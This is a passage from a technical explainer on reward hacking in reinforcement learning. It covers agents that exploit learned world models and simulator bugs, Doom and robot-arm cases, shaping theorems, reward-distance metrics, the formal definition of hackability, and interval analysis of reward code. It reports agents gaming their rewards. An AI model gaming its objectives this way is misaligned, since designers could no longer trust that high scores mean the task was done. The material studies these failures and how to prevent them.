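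Analysing the reward code alone might have caught the carbon fault. The search set the atoms' positions directly, so every arrangement the program accepted was reachable. An analyst could have minimised the energy formula and found the atoms piled on top of one another. The humanoid's case is harder because its controller sets only joint forces, and physics determines the resulting positions.

### Simulators learned from data

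All of these simulators have rules that someone wrote down. A world model is a neural network that learns to predict the next state from recorded examples, and an agent can train inside it as if it were the real environment. It has no line of code that makes objects persist or walls solid. If it has learned such a rule, the rule may hold only in situations similar to its training data.

Ha and Schmidhuber, in *World Models* (2018), used 10,000 random runs of a scene from the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs, to train a network to simulate that scene. They then trained an agent inside the simulation, rewarding it for the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting during some runs. It could also move in ways that extinguished fireballs as they formed, which is impossible in the real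 game. The agent could read the network's internal memory, which made the network's weaknesses easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber could make the model's predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature. They trained agents at several temperatures and then tested them in the real game:

| Temperature | Average survival in the learned model | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
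| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy survived for 210 steps in the real game, so the agents that scored best in the learned model did no better there than chance. At a temperature of 0.10, they didn't need to exploit anything, because the model predicted only one kind of future, in which monsters never fire whatever the agent does. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the model harder to exploit but eventually made the task too hard to learn. Scores also varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of 556 steps in the real game at 1.15, so the exact best temperature means little.

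As with the aircraft, a limit on reward would not have helped, because 2,100 steps was also a legitimate perfect score.

Learned simulators have improved greatly since then, but the problem remains. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it, entirely inside a world model with 1.4 billion parameters. In one exploit, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved towards it.

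The researchers ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded what happened and retrained the model on the recordings. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5. The final policy lifted the real box in eight of ten attempts. This is good evidence that the retrained model was accurate enough for this policy and task, but it doesn't rule out remaining exploits, which an eighth round might have found.

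*WoVR* (2026) also describes robot policies that earn credit for false successes when a world model generates plausible-looking but physically wrong video. A survey, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), lists errors to measure, such as objects that disappear, teleport or pass into each other, and recommends testing a learned simulator with policies that search for its flaws.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect exploits. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares two transition functions, T for the real environment and T′ for the model. With J for expected return, the pair is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

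J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In other words, the first policy is better in reality and the second is better in the model. If the agent may use any policy, including those whose rules change over time, the pair of transition functions is exploitable unless both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. A similar result holds for large sets of policies whose rules stay fixed.

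The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the two policies may differ only slightly in return and training may never find either of them. Wrong probabilities are enough for the theorem to apply, even without any state that is impossible in reality. The paper also derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead the agent may plan. Within that limit, a weaker guarantee holds, which tolerates small errors. But the definition doesn't depend on the model being learned, so it applies equally to a hand-written physics engine that only approximates the real world.

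### Weird machines

Thomas Dullien, a security researcher, developed a theory of unintended program states in *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability* (2017). A programmer has an intended machine in mind, with a limited set of states and rules for moving between them. The computer that runs the program has vastly more states. Some correspond to an intended state, and some are brief stages between one intended state and the next. Dullien calls the rest weird states.

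A program that enters a weird state usually keeps running. It applies its ordinary instructions to data they were never meant for, which produces more weird states. Anyone who controls the input can steer the program through these states. The instructions and the weird states together form a weird machine, and the inputs are its program.

The cart fits this description well. In the intended machine, the cart rolls along the track or bounces off a wall no faster than it arrived. A cart that is 5 cm inside the wall and still moving backwards at 5 m/s is not part of any such bounce. The simulator applies its usual update anyway, and the motor commands determine the exit speed, because a cart 1 mm deeper leaves 2 m/s faster. An agent with fine enough control could choose that speed.

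An even clearer example from Lehman and colleagues is a 1997 class project at the University of Texas at Austin, in which students wrote programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe against each other on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. These wins depended on a state that the rules of tic-tac-toe don't include, in which the opponent's memory is full.

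The sliding humanoid is not a weird state, since the physics engine simulated a fallen body correctly. Its designers called that state unreachable because they hadn't imagined it, and a perfect implementation would have reached it too. Whether a simulator's state counts as weird is often a matter of judgement, because few simulators come with a written specification of their intended states. Box surfing, for example, could be a weird state or an ordinary consequence of a careless motor rule.

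An attacker who forces a program into a weird state does not always gain control over what it does next. Dullien compared two versions of a small program, assuming an attacker who can flip one bit of memory, and proved that only one version is exploitable.

### Reachable in principle and reached in practice

An agent may never find the cart's wall. Reversing earns negative reward, and an agent that learns early to drive forwards has little reason to try anything else. The fast states are still reachable, but whether the agent finds them during training depends on the algorithm, the network's size, the length of training and luck.

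Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated tasks. They trained agents on each flawed reward, varying the network's parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the agents' performance on the intended reward. Five of the nine flawed rewards led to poor performance on the intended reward. In four of those five cases, behaviour changed abruptly once the network was large enough.

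One of the four involved cars merging onto a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the reward was average speed. Smaller networks slowed the traffic a little and let their car merge. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which kept everyone else moving fast and left its passengers stuck. A stationary car was reachable for every network, but testing only the smaller ones would not have revealed the problem.

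Greater precision had a similar effect. When Pan and colleagues let the agent choose its acceleration in finer increments, its reward stayed about the same but its performance on the intended measure fell. In the Atari game Riverraid, some agents rewarded for surviving without shooting also exploited a simulator bug. It held their plane still at the start of a level while the game ran on, so they earned a high reward.

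The network sizes in these experiments are now outdated, and the four sudden changes occurred with rewards that the researchers had deliberately made faulty. We can't use the results to estimate how often a larger agent will find a new exploit in an ordinary task. But they show that finding no exploits with one agent is little evidence that a more capable agent won't find any.

Training time, as well as size, affects which states an agent reaches. In hide-and-seek, the hiders needed about 25 million episodes to start using boxes and walls as tools, and the seekers needed another 75 million to learn to use ramps. Box surfing came later, although the movement rule that allowed it had been in place from the first episode. In HalfCheetah, better settings were enough for an existing algorithm to produce cartwheeling.

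More capable training doesn't always mean more hacking. Amigo and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot to push a cube into a goal, with small rewards along the way. When episodes lasted 64 steps, a standard algorithm, PPO, learned to collect the small rewards by repeatedly approaching the cube and backing away. Under the same conditions, their own method, which learned from far fewer samples, pushed the cube into the goal. They had to double the episode length before PPO learned a policy they could put on the real robot. This is a single task, and they weren't testing the effect of capability, but the weaker learner was the one that got stuck on the hack, because it never found the larger reward for finishing.

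## What can be proved about a reward function under any dynamics?

The four-legged robot that kept approaching its cube and backing away was collecting small bonuses for progress. Adding such bonuses is called reward shaping, and designers do it because an agent rewarded only for finishing may never finish by chance, which leaves it nothing to learn from. With the right formula for the bonus, a designer can rule out this kind of hack without knowing anything about the simulator.

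### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied bonuses computed from a potential Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A designer might set Φ to minus the distance to the goal, so that F rewards moving closer and penalises moving away. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to a reward R leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the transition function.

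The proof is short. Over the first T steps of any run, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each step subtracts the potential that the step before it added. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as the run continues, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

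This argument holds even if the states don't follow one another in a physically sensible way. If a box teleports into a robot's hand, for example, the bonuses still add up to −Φ(s₀). But the theorem covers only the bonus. If R itself rewards speed, as the cart's reward does, the agent gains as much from the wall as it did without the bonus.

When a run ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and the agent can gain by stopping in a state with a high potential. Setting Φ to zero in every final state removes the problem, but the reward code then needs information about when the environment ends a run.

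### Why other bonuses are unsafe somewhere

The theorem has a converse. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) states that for any other added term, there is some reward and some transition function for which no policy is optimal both with and without the term.

For a bonus that depends only on s and s′, the reason is easy to see. Choose a state z where the agent can rest forever, and assume that resting earns no bonus. (Subtracting a constant from the bonus arranges this without changing which policies are best.) From a state s, the agent can go straight to z and earn F(s, z), or it can go through s′ and earn F(s, s′) + γF(s′, z). If the two routes earn the same for every s and s′, then

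F(s, s′) = F(s, z) − γF(s′, z)

This is a potential-based bonus with Φ(s) = −F(s, z). So for any other bonus, the two routes earn different amounts for some pair of states. One can then construct an environment that offers only these two routes from s, and a reward R that makes the route with the smaller bonus better by half the difference between the bonuses, so that adding the bonus makes the other route better.

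This proof constructs an environment specifically to make the bonus fail, and the designer's own environment may be nothing like it. An analyst who finds a non-potential bonus in reward code should therefore treat it as a warning until there is an example of the bonus failing in the designer's environment.

### A loop of three states

Suppose an agent starts at A, three steps from a goal. It can move from A to B and from B to C. From C it can either enter the goal, which earns a reward of 10 and ends the run, or go back to A. The discount factor is 0.99.

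One designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the goal and forgets to penalise steps back. Another uses a potential Φ equal to minus the number of steps remaining, so Φ is −3 at A, −2 at B, −1 at C and 0 at the goal.

| Move | Faulty bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1.02 |
| B to C | 1 | 1.01 |
| C to goal | 1 | 1.00 |
| C to A | 0 | −1.97 |

The bonuses differ by at most 0.02 on the way to the goal. The step back makes nearly all the difference to the returns:

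| Reward | Return for finishing | Return for circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 9.80 | 0 |
| Faulty bonus | 12.77 | 67.00 |
| Potential-based bonus | 12.80 | 3.00 |

With the faulty bonus, the best policy never reaches the goal. With the potential-based bonus, finishing beats circling by 9.80, the same margin as with no bonus. The potential-based bonuses over each lap still add up to slightly more than zero (1.02 + 1.01 − 1.97 = 0.06), but this gives circling no advantage, because an agent that circles forever collects a discounted total of 3 from the bonus and an agent that finishes collects the same 3 in its first three steps.

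The same mistake rewarded a bicycle agent for riding in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to Krakovna's spreadsheet, the agent received reward for progress towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it gained reward on every lap. A potential based on distance to the goal would have penalised the part of each lap spent riding away.

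The soccer robot vibrated against the ball because it earned a bonus for each touch. If a touch earns 1 and the robot touches the ball at every other step, the bonuses are worth about 50 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the bonus instead comes from a potential Φ that is 1 when the robot is touching the ball and 0 when it isn't, making contact earns 0.99. Breaking contact one step later loses 1, which is discounted to 0.99, so vibrating earns nothing overall. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known shaping "bugs" to bonuses that are not potential-based.

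An analyst could suspect both faults from the reward code alone. The cart's reward shows how knowledge of the simulator can add to such a reading. The simulator computes x′ as x + 0.02v′, so the velocity v′ equals 50(x′ − x). With γ at 0.99, this can be split into two parts:

v′ = [γ × 50x′ − 50x] + 0.5x′

The bracket is a potential-based bonus with Φ = 50x, which doesn't change the ranking of policies as long as the cart's position grows more slowly than discounting shrinks the bonus. Rewarding the cart for velocity is therefore equivalent to giving it a reward of 0.5 per step for every metre it is ahead of the origin. A bounce that puts it 90 m further along the track adds 45 to this equivalent reward at each step. This isn't apparent from the reward code, which only returns v′.

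### Comparing two rewards without training

Designers often want to compare a candidate reward, perhaps learned from human judgements, with one they trust. Testing the candidate by training an agent on it can mislead them. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, until a change in the environment makes A unreachable. It then goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

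Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the two reward functions directly. It first removes any potential-based bonus by converting each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters are random variables. A is an action, and S and S′ are states drawn independently of each other. Adding a potential-based bonus to R changes the averages by just enough to cancel it. EPIC then draws transitions from a chosen coverage distribution and computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

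A low distance limits the regret, which is the return an agent loses under the trusted reward R by following the best policy for the candidate:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the trusted reward. The factor K depends on the environment and is large enough that, at any given time, neither optimal policy makes a transition with more than K times the probability the coverage distribution assigns to it. If the analyst knows nothing about the dynamics and samples all transitions equally, K can be as large as the number of transitions.

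That number can be far too big. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a 10 × 10 gridworld in which the agent can only move to a neighbouring square. With four actions there are 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but fewer than 400 can occur. If every reward is either 1 or −1, γ is 0.99 and the EPIC distance is only 0.01, the bound on regret is at least 640,000 when K is 40,000, although no two returns can differ by more than 200. Restricting the coverage to possible moves lowers the bound to about 6,400, which is still too far above 200 to be useful.

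The evidence that EPIC works in practice comes from experiments. In a simulated maze, two learned rewards with distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward produced nearly expert agents, while two with distances of 0.57 and 0.78 produced poor ones. Gleave and colleagues also built a reward called Mirage to defeat the method. It matched the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gave a higher reward than the goal did. When the sampled transitions came from an expert, who never went near the spot, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005. With a mixture of expert and random behaviour, it was 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward.

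A method that ignores the dynamics also can't prove that a difference between two rewards matters. Gleave and colleagues point out that if an environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same, so the regret is always zero, however different the rewards are.

### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it evaluates rewards on transitions such as a household robot teleporting across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) argues that a learned reward function is not trained on such transitions, so its values there are likely to be arbitrary. Hand-written reward code at least returns what its programmer wrote, though the programmer may never have considered such transitions either.

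They proposed Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws next states from a model of the environment instead. To show the problem, they built a reward that matched the true reward on every possible transition and was random noise on impossible ones. In a task with bouncing balls, its distance from the true reward was 0.642 under EPIC and zero under DARD. Agents trained on this reward did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward.

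In a robot-arm task, an agent trained on one learned reward scored 82.3, and an agent trained on another scored 32.8. EPIC measured the first reward's distance from the true reward as 0.182 and the second's as 0.165, wrongly ranking the second as better. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.050 and 0.064, but this small gap doesn't show how much worse the second reward was. The evidence comes from two simple environments with five repetitions each.

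DARD also works badly when all the transitions available from a state earn nearly the same reward, as often happens with short time steps. The cart has this problem on the open track, where a 0.02 s step barely changes its velocity. A model of the environment can also omit the transitions that matter. A model of the intended physics contains no jump from −5 to 95 m/s, so the comparison will miss any difference in the rewards that two functions give for that jump.

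Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection to EPIC in *STARC*. They prove that no constant multiple of the EPIC distance bounds regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. Large rewards on impossible transitions can dominate the distance without affecting any return. Their own family of distances uses the transition function and bounds this regret from above and below. A distance of zero means that two rewards rank all policies identically.

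They measured how well each distance correlated with regret across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. DARD's small lead over EPIC doesn't contradict Wulfe and colleagues, because these rewards were randomly generated rather than learned and had no unreliable region for DARD to avoid.

STARC distances are less exact when they are estimated from samples. In a robot-arm simulation, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90, when the true value is zero, although unrelated and opposite rewards had larger estimated distances. Nyanhongo and colleagues add that computing these distances requires estimating long-run value, which can take about as much computation as training a policy. They also find that EPIC and DARD are sensitive to transitions missing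 from the sample, and propose a version with extra averaging terms to reduce the error.

### When is a pair of rewards hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether improving one reward can ever make another worse. Two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

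J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. The condition has the same form as the definition of an exploitable world model, with two rewards in place of two transition functions.

In the simplest example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. The owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the pair of reward functions is unhackable. A set of rooms that scores higher under the robot's reward includes at least one more of the attic and bedroom. Losing the kitchen can at most cancel that gain, so the owner is never worse off.

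This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first policy scores 1 on the robot's reward and the second scores 0.9. On the owner's reward, the first scores 1 and the second scores 1.9, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

This happens very generally. The environment enters the definition through visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

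F_π(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ × (1 if the agent takes action a in state s at time t, otherwise 0)]

The expected return of a policy π is the sum of R(s, a) × F_π(s, a) over all states and actions, where R(s, a) is the reward averaged over the possible next states and F_π(s, a) is the policy's visit count for that state and action. The dynamics determine both the average reward and which visit counts a policy can produce.

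If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, the return under a given reward function rises fastest in one direction. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. A set that contains every small variation on some policy also contains the policy reached by taking such a step from it.

According to the paper's abstract, two rewards can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. The theorem also allows pairs that rank all policies identically, such as a non-constant reward and its potential-shaped copy. Every other pair is hackable unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same return. The theorem covers finite environments in which every state is reachable, and it makes no other assumption about the dynamics.

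If rewards are compared only over a finite set of policies, and at least two of those policies have different visit counts, then every reward has an unhackable partner that is not equivalent to it and does not give every policy the same value. The set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment is one such set. Considering only policies that are close to optimal, or that almost always choose the same action in each state, is not enough, because those sets still contain all the small variations on some policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the set much further and proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to just two policies, the best one for that reward and a reference policy.

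This definition is strict, like the one for world models. Two reward functions count as hackable even if they disagree only slightly, and only about policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

Whether two particular rewards are equivalent can still depend on the environment. Suppose a second designer caps the cart's reward at 5. If the speed never exceeds 5 m/s, the capped and uncapped rewards are identical in every reachable state, so every policy earns the same under both. If the cart can bounce off the wall, a short detour backwards can earn far more than driving straight ahead under the uncapped reward, but it earns less under the capped one. The pair is therefore hackable only in the environment with the bounce, even though the reward code is the same in both.

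### What reward code can settle alone

An analyst who has only the reward code, the discount factor and the rule for ending a run can establish:

- whether a bonus is potential-based, and therefore harmless in every environment
- whether two rewards differ only by a positive scale factor and a potential-based bonus, and therefore have the same optimal policies in every environment
- a limit on the reward for a single step, though possibly a very loose one.

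The analyst needs the environment as well to establish:

- whether a bonus that isn't potential-based changes the best policy in the task at hand
- whether two rewards that disagree on some inputs disagree on any that can occur
- how much return an agent would lose by optimising one reward instead of another
- whether an agent can reach a highly rewarded state, and whether the detour is worth it.

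## Why do sound reward bounds over all inputs give false alarms?

An analyser given only the reward code has to allow for every input the code accepts, including inputs the simulator never produces. Interval analysis is the simplest way to compute a sound bound over all these inputs, and it can be done by hand. It replaces each number in the program with the range it might lie in.

### Interval analysis by hand

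The interval [a, b] stands for all the numbers from a to b. The rules for adding and subtracting intervals are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

Subtraction pairs opposite ends of the two intervals because a difference is smallest when the first number is at its minimum and the second is at its maximum. Multiplying by a positive constant multiplies both ends. When an "if" could go either way, the analyser works through both branches and keeps the smallest interval that covers both results. Loops need extra techniques, but short reward code often has no loops.

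Suppose a robot arm's reward is 1 − d − 0.1e, where d is the distance to its target, between 0 and 2 m, and e is the motor effort, between 0 and 4. Then 1 − d lies in [−1, 1], and subtracting 0.1e, which lies in [0, 0.4], gives reward bounds of [−1.4, 1]. These bounds are exact for the declared ranges because each input appears only once.

If a variable appears twice, the rules treat the two appearances as unrelated. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues, 2003) gives the example X − 0.2X, with X between 0 and 1. The subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 0.2] = [−0.2, 1], but the true range is [0, 0.8]. The paper's analyser first simplifies the expression to 0.8X, which gives the true range.

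In that example, the code contains everything needed for an exact bound. A better method can therefore lower the reported bound B to M_all, the true maximum over all inputs, but not to M_reach, the maximum over reachable states. M_reach depends on three kinds of facts that aren't in the reward code: the ranges of single inputs, the relations between inputs, and the combinations of branches that can occur together.

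### Inputs without ranges

The cart's reward code receives its velocity as a bare 64-bit number, so the interval for the reward runs up to 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Widely used environments have the same problem. Gymnasium is a library of reinforcement learning environments, and the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page documents one of them, a four-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. The page lists every position and velocity with a minimum of −Inf and a maximum of Inf. With the default settings, the four terms of the reward have these intervals:

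| Term | What limits it | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for staying healthy | A constant in the code | [0, 1] |
| Reward for forward speed | Nothing | (−∞, ∞) |
| Cost of motor commands | Eight commands, each declared to be between −1 and 1 | [0, 4] |
| Cost of contact forces | The code clips each of 78 force components to between −1 and 1 | [0, 0.039] |

The reward is the sum of the first two terms minus the last two. Three of the terms have modest limits, but the forward speed makes the upper bound infinite. The environment ends a run when any state value stops being finite, but a speed of 10³⁰⁰ m/s would pass this check.

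If a designer declares a top speed of 10 m/s, the reward bound becomes 11 and every alarm about higher rewards disappears. But the top speed is a claim about how the simulated robot can move, and nothing in the reward code supports it. An estimate based on ordinary walking could easily be wrong, as the cartwheeling HalfCheetah showed. The limit on contact forces is better supported because the reward code enforces it by clipping, so it holds whatever the physics engine does.

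### Lost relations between inputs

Consider a robot arm that handles a cube with 5 cm sides. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification of the Lego task would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face. A designer might therefore add the term

20 × (t − b)

where t and b are the heights in metres of the centres of the top and bottom faces. The term is 1 when the cube is upright and −1 when it is upside down.

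If the designer declares that each height is between 0 and 2 m, interval analysis gives t − b a range of [−2, 2] and the term a range of [−40, 40]. The term can reach 40 only if the top face is 2 m up while the bottom face is on the table. The two faces of a rigid 5 cm cube are always 5 cm apart, so t − b stays within ±0.05 m and the term within ±1. Any alarm about values above 1 is therefore false.

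To solve this, the designer has to declare that the difference between the two heights, t − b, lies between −0.05 and 0.05. Tighter ranges for each height aren't enough. If both heights lie between 0 and h, their difference can be anything from −h to h, so a bound of 1 would require h to be 5 cm, and the arm could never lift the cube. The analyser also needs a way to store the relation between the heights. Blanchet and colleagues used octagons, which are sets of constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. Processing time for an octagon grows cubically with the number of variables. Polyhedra can express more general linear relations but take exponential time.

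The relation is again a claim about the environment, and it depends on the cube being rigid and both heights coming from the same moment. Until version 5, some of the positions that Ant reported alongside its reward lagged one simulation step behind the others. If t lagged in the same way while the cube was falling at 3 m/s, with steps of 0.01 s, the top face would appear 3 cm too high, making the difference 8 cm and the term 1.6.

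Sometimes the designer can avoid the declaration by rewriting the code. If z is the height of the cube's centre and θ is its tilt, then

t = z + 0.025 cos θ and b = z − 0.025 cos θ

The term simplifies to cos θ, which always lies between −1 and 1. The bound is then exact and depends only on the cosine's range.

### Impossible combinations of branches

A pick-and-place reward might add 1 if the arm has grasped the block and another 1 if the gripper is open, to encourage the arm to let go at the end. Interval analysis gives [0, 1] after the first test and [0, 2] after the second. If an open gripper can't hold anything, the true maximum is 1, so an alarm about a reward of 2 is false.

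A better analyser can remove this alarm if the contradiction between the two conditions is in the reward code itself. Suppose the code computes both from the distance between the fingers, with "grasped" requiring less than 4 cm and "open" more than 6 cm. The analyser misses the contradiction only because it merges the branches after the first test and does not record which one produced the 1. Blanchet and colleagues delayed such merges by analysing the rest of a function separately for each branch. Because the number of cases can double at every test, they did this only in a few functions that the user selected.

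They also used decision trees that link true-or-false variables to numerical ones. Some groups of linked variables included 36 true-or-false variables, which made the analysis very slow, so they allowed at most three of these per group.

If the simulator supplies the two conditions as separate inputs, nothing in the reward code rules out both being true. The designer can declare that they never hold together, but the declaration may be false. For example, if "open" means that the agent has commanded the gripper to open, both conditions hold for the fraction of a second before the fingers move. The alarm about a reward of 2 would then be correct, and an agent could earn that reward repeatedly by opening and closing the gripper around the block.

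### How Astrée cut its false alarms

Blanchet and colleagues built their analyser, later known as Astrée, for control software like that used in nuclear plants and fly-by-wire aircraft. It is designed to prove that a program never divides by zero, overflows or reads outside an array. They estimated that a false-alarm rate of 5% on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would require several person-years of manual proof.

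To refine the analyser, they started with a program that had run for ten years without such an error, so they could assume that every alarm was false. They traced sample alarms to their causes and changed the analyser to deal with each cause. One change typically removed dozens of alarms, and sometimes hundreds. On their main program, which had 132,000 lines of C, false alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 in some versions.

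The only facts they gave the analyser about the outside world were the ranges of a few hardware inputs and the longest time the system would run. The time limit mattered because simple intervals had raised many alarms about counters that might overflow. These counters go up by at most one per clock tick, so limiting the number of ticks also limits the count. A signed 32-bit counter incremented every 10 ms overflows after about 249 days. If the designer declares that the system never runs for more than a day, the alarm goes away, but the system still fails if someone leaves it running for nine months.

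Most of the other improvements used relations that were already in the code. In a version of the main program with its macros expanded, the analyser created 2,600 octagons with an average of four variables each, but only 400 were useful. Blanchet and colleagues don't report how many alarms each improvement removed.

Astrée is therefore an imperfect precedent for reward code. Its users had a huge program with a few inputs, and they could remove many alarms by studying the program more closely. Reward code is usually short, so studying it closely takes little effort but soon stops helping. Its inputs come from an entire physics engine, and most of the facts needed to rule out false alarms are in that engine. However, a twenty-line reward function may raise only one or two alarms, which a person has time to investigate.

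Astrée's low alarm count also depended on tuning the analyser to one family of programs. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) describes a follow-up analyser for multithreaded programs. It still left 2,136 alarms on a large industrial program, and their origins were difficult to trace.

### A declaration that silences a true alarm

In the cube and gripper examples, the declarations removed alarms that were probably false. The cart's bounce off the wall shows what happens when the alarm is true. The designer wants to know whether the reward can exceed 5, and the answer depends on the declared top speed:

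| Declared top speed | Reported bound | Alarm above 5? | Is the declaration true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | Yes | Nothing to check |
| 200 m/s | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 m/s | 5 | No | No |

Without a declared speed range, the analyser correctly warns that the reward can exceed 5, but it reports an absurd speed of 10³⁰⁸ m/s. A designer who sees this will conclude that the analyser needs a range, and will supply the one the motor and drag were meant to guarantee. The warning then disappears, although the cart can still leave the wall at about 195 m/s.

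A declared limit of 200 m/s would have preserved the warning and given a useful bound. But the only way to arrive at that number is to work out what happens at the wall, and a designer who has done so no longer needs the alarm. The analyser treats the true declaration and the false one alike, because the reward code offers no evidence for or against either. (A check while the simulator runs could expose the false one, but only if the cart reaches the wall.)

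The designer could instead write the limit into the code by returning the smaller of v′ and 5. The bound of 5 would then be proven for the reward, but the cart could still bounce off the wall at the same speed.

### Hacks with ordinary rewards

Even a perfectly tight bound can miss a hack. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes the Lego-stacking arm that flipped its brick. The published reward is always between 0 and 1. It gives 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it on the other, with smaller gradations for getting closer.

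The flip was one of several failures they encountered while designing these rewards. They had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, so the agent could earn it by turning the brick over. If that early version also paid 0.25, the flip earned a quarter of the reward for stacking. The total over a run would not have looked suspicious either, because a flipped brick could earn at most 37.5 in 150 steps, while policies that stacked reliably earned more than 100.

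Popov and colleagues tested for a grasp by checking whether the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". Whether this claim about the environment is true depends on where one measures the height. When a 5 cm cube lies flat on a table, its centre is 2.5 cm up whichever face is on top, so a test of the centre's height correctly fails. But the centre of its original bottom face rises from 0 cm to 5 cm when the cube is turned upside down, so a test of that point's height passes even with no arm near the cube. An analyst who assumed that the arm must be holding any high brick would have excluded exactly the states the agent exploited.

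Another agent grasped the brick but didn't stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Every reward was again of ordinary size.

### A cost that was always zero

Analysing reward code alone can also make a term look active when the environment never activates it. Ant's contact cost is meant to penalise the robot for hitting things hard. According to the Ant page, users of version 3 and earlier reported that contact forces were always 0 when they used a release later than 2.0 of mujoco-py, a Python interface to MuJoCo.

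In *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, a bug report on GitHub, a user reported that the last 84 of the 111 numbers describing the state were always zero, although the robot was standing on the ground. Another user pointed out that this made the rewards in Ant and Humanoid, a two-legged walking task, depend on the version of MuJoCo. The reward code still subtracted the contact cost.

Interval analysis would have given the contact cost in Ant a range of [0, 0.039]. This range is sound because the cost was always 0, which lies inside it, but the analysis would not have shown that the cost never changed. The missing cost in Ant was small compared with the bonus of 1 for staying healthy. In Humanoid, according to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, the contact cost is capped at 10 per step, twice the bonus for staying upright, so the missing cost could in principle have mattered more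 there.

The cause was different in version 4. The Humanoid page attributes the zero cost to a bug, and its version history lists the term as removed in version 4 and restored in version 5. Ant's version 4 left the cost out by default. Anyone reading the version 4 code could have noticed the missing term, but in earlier versions the code looked correct and the zeros came from outside it.

Version 5 also fixed a fault that gave both robots the health bonus at every step, even when they were unhealthy. An analyst looking at the reward code alone could have caught this by setting a robot's height outside the healthy range and checking whether the code still gave the bonus.

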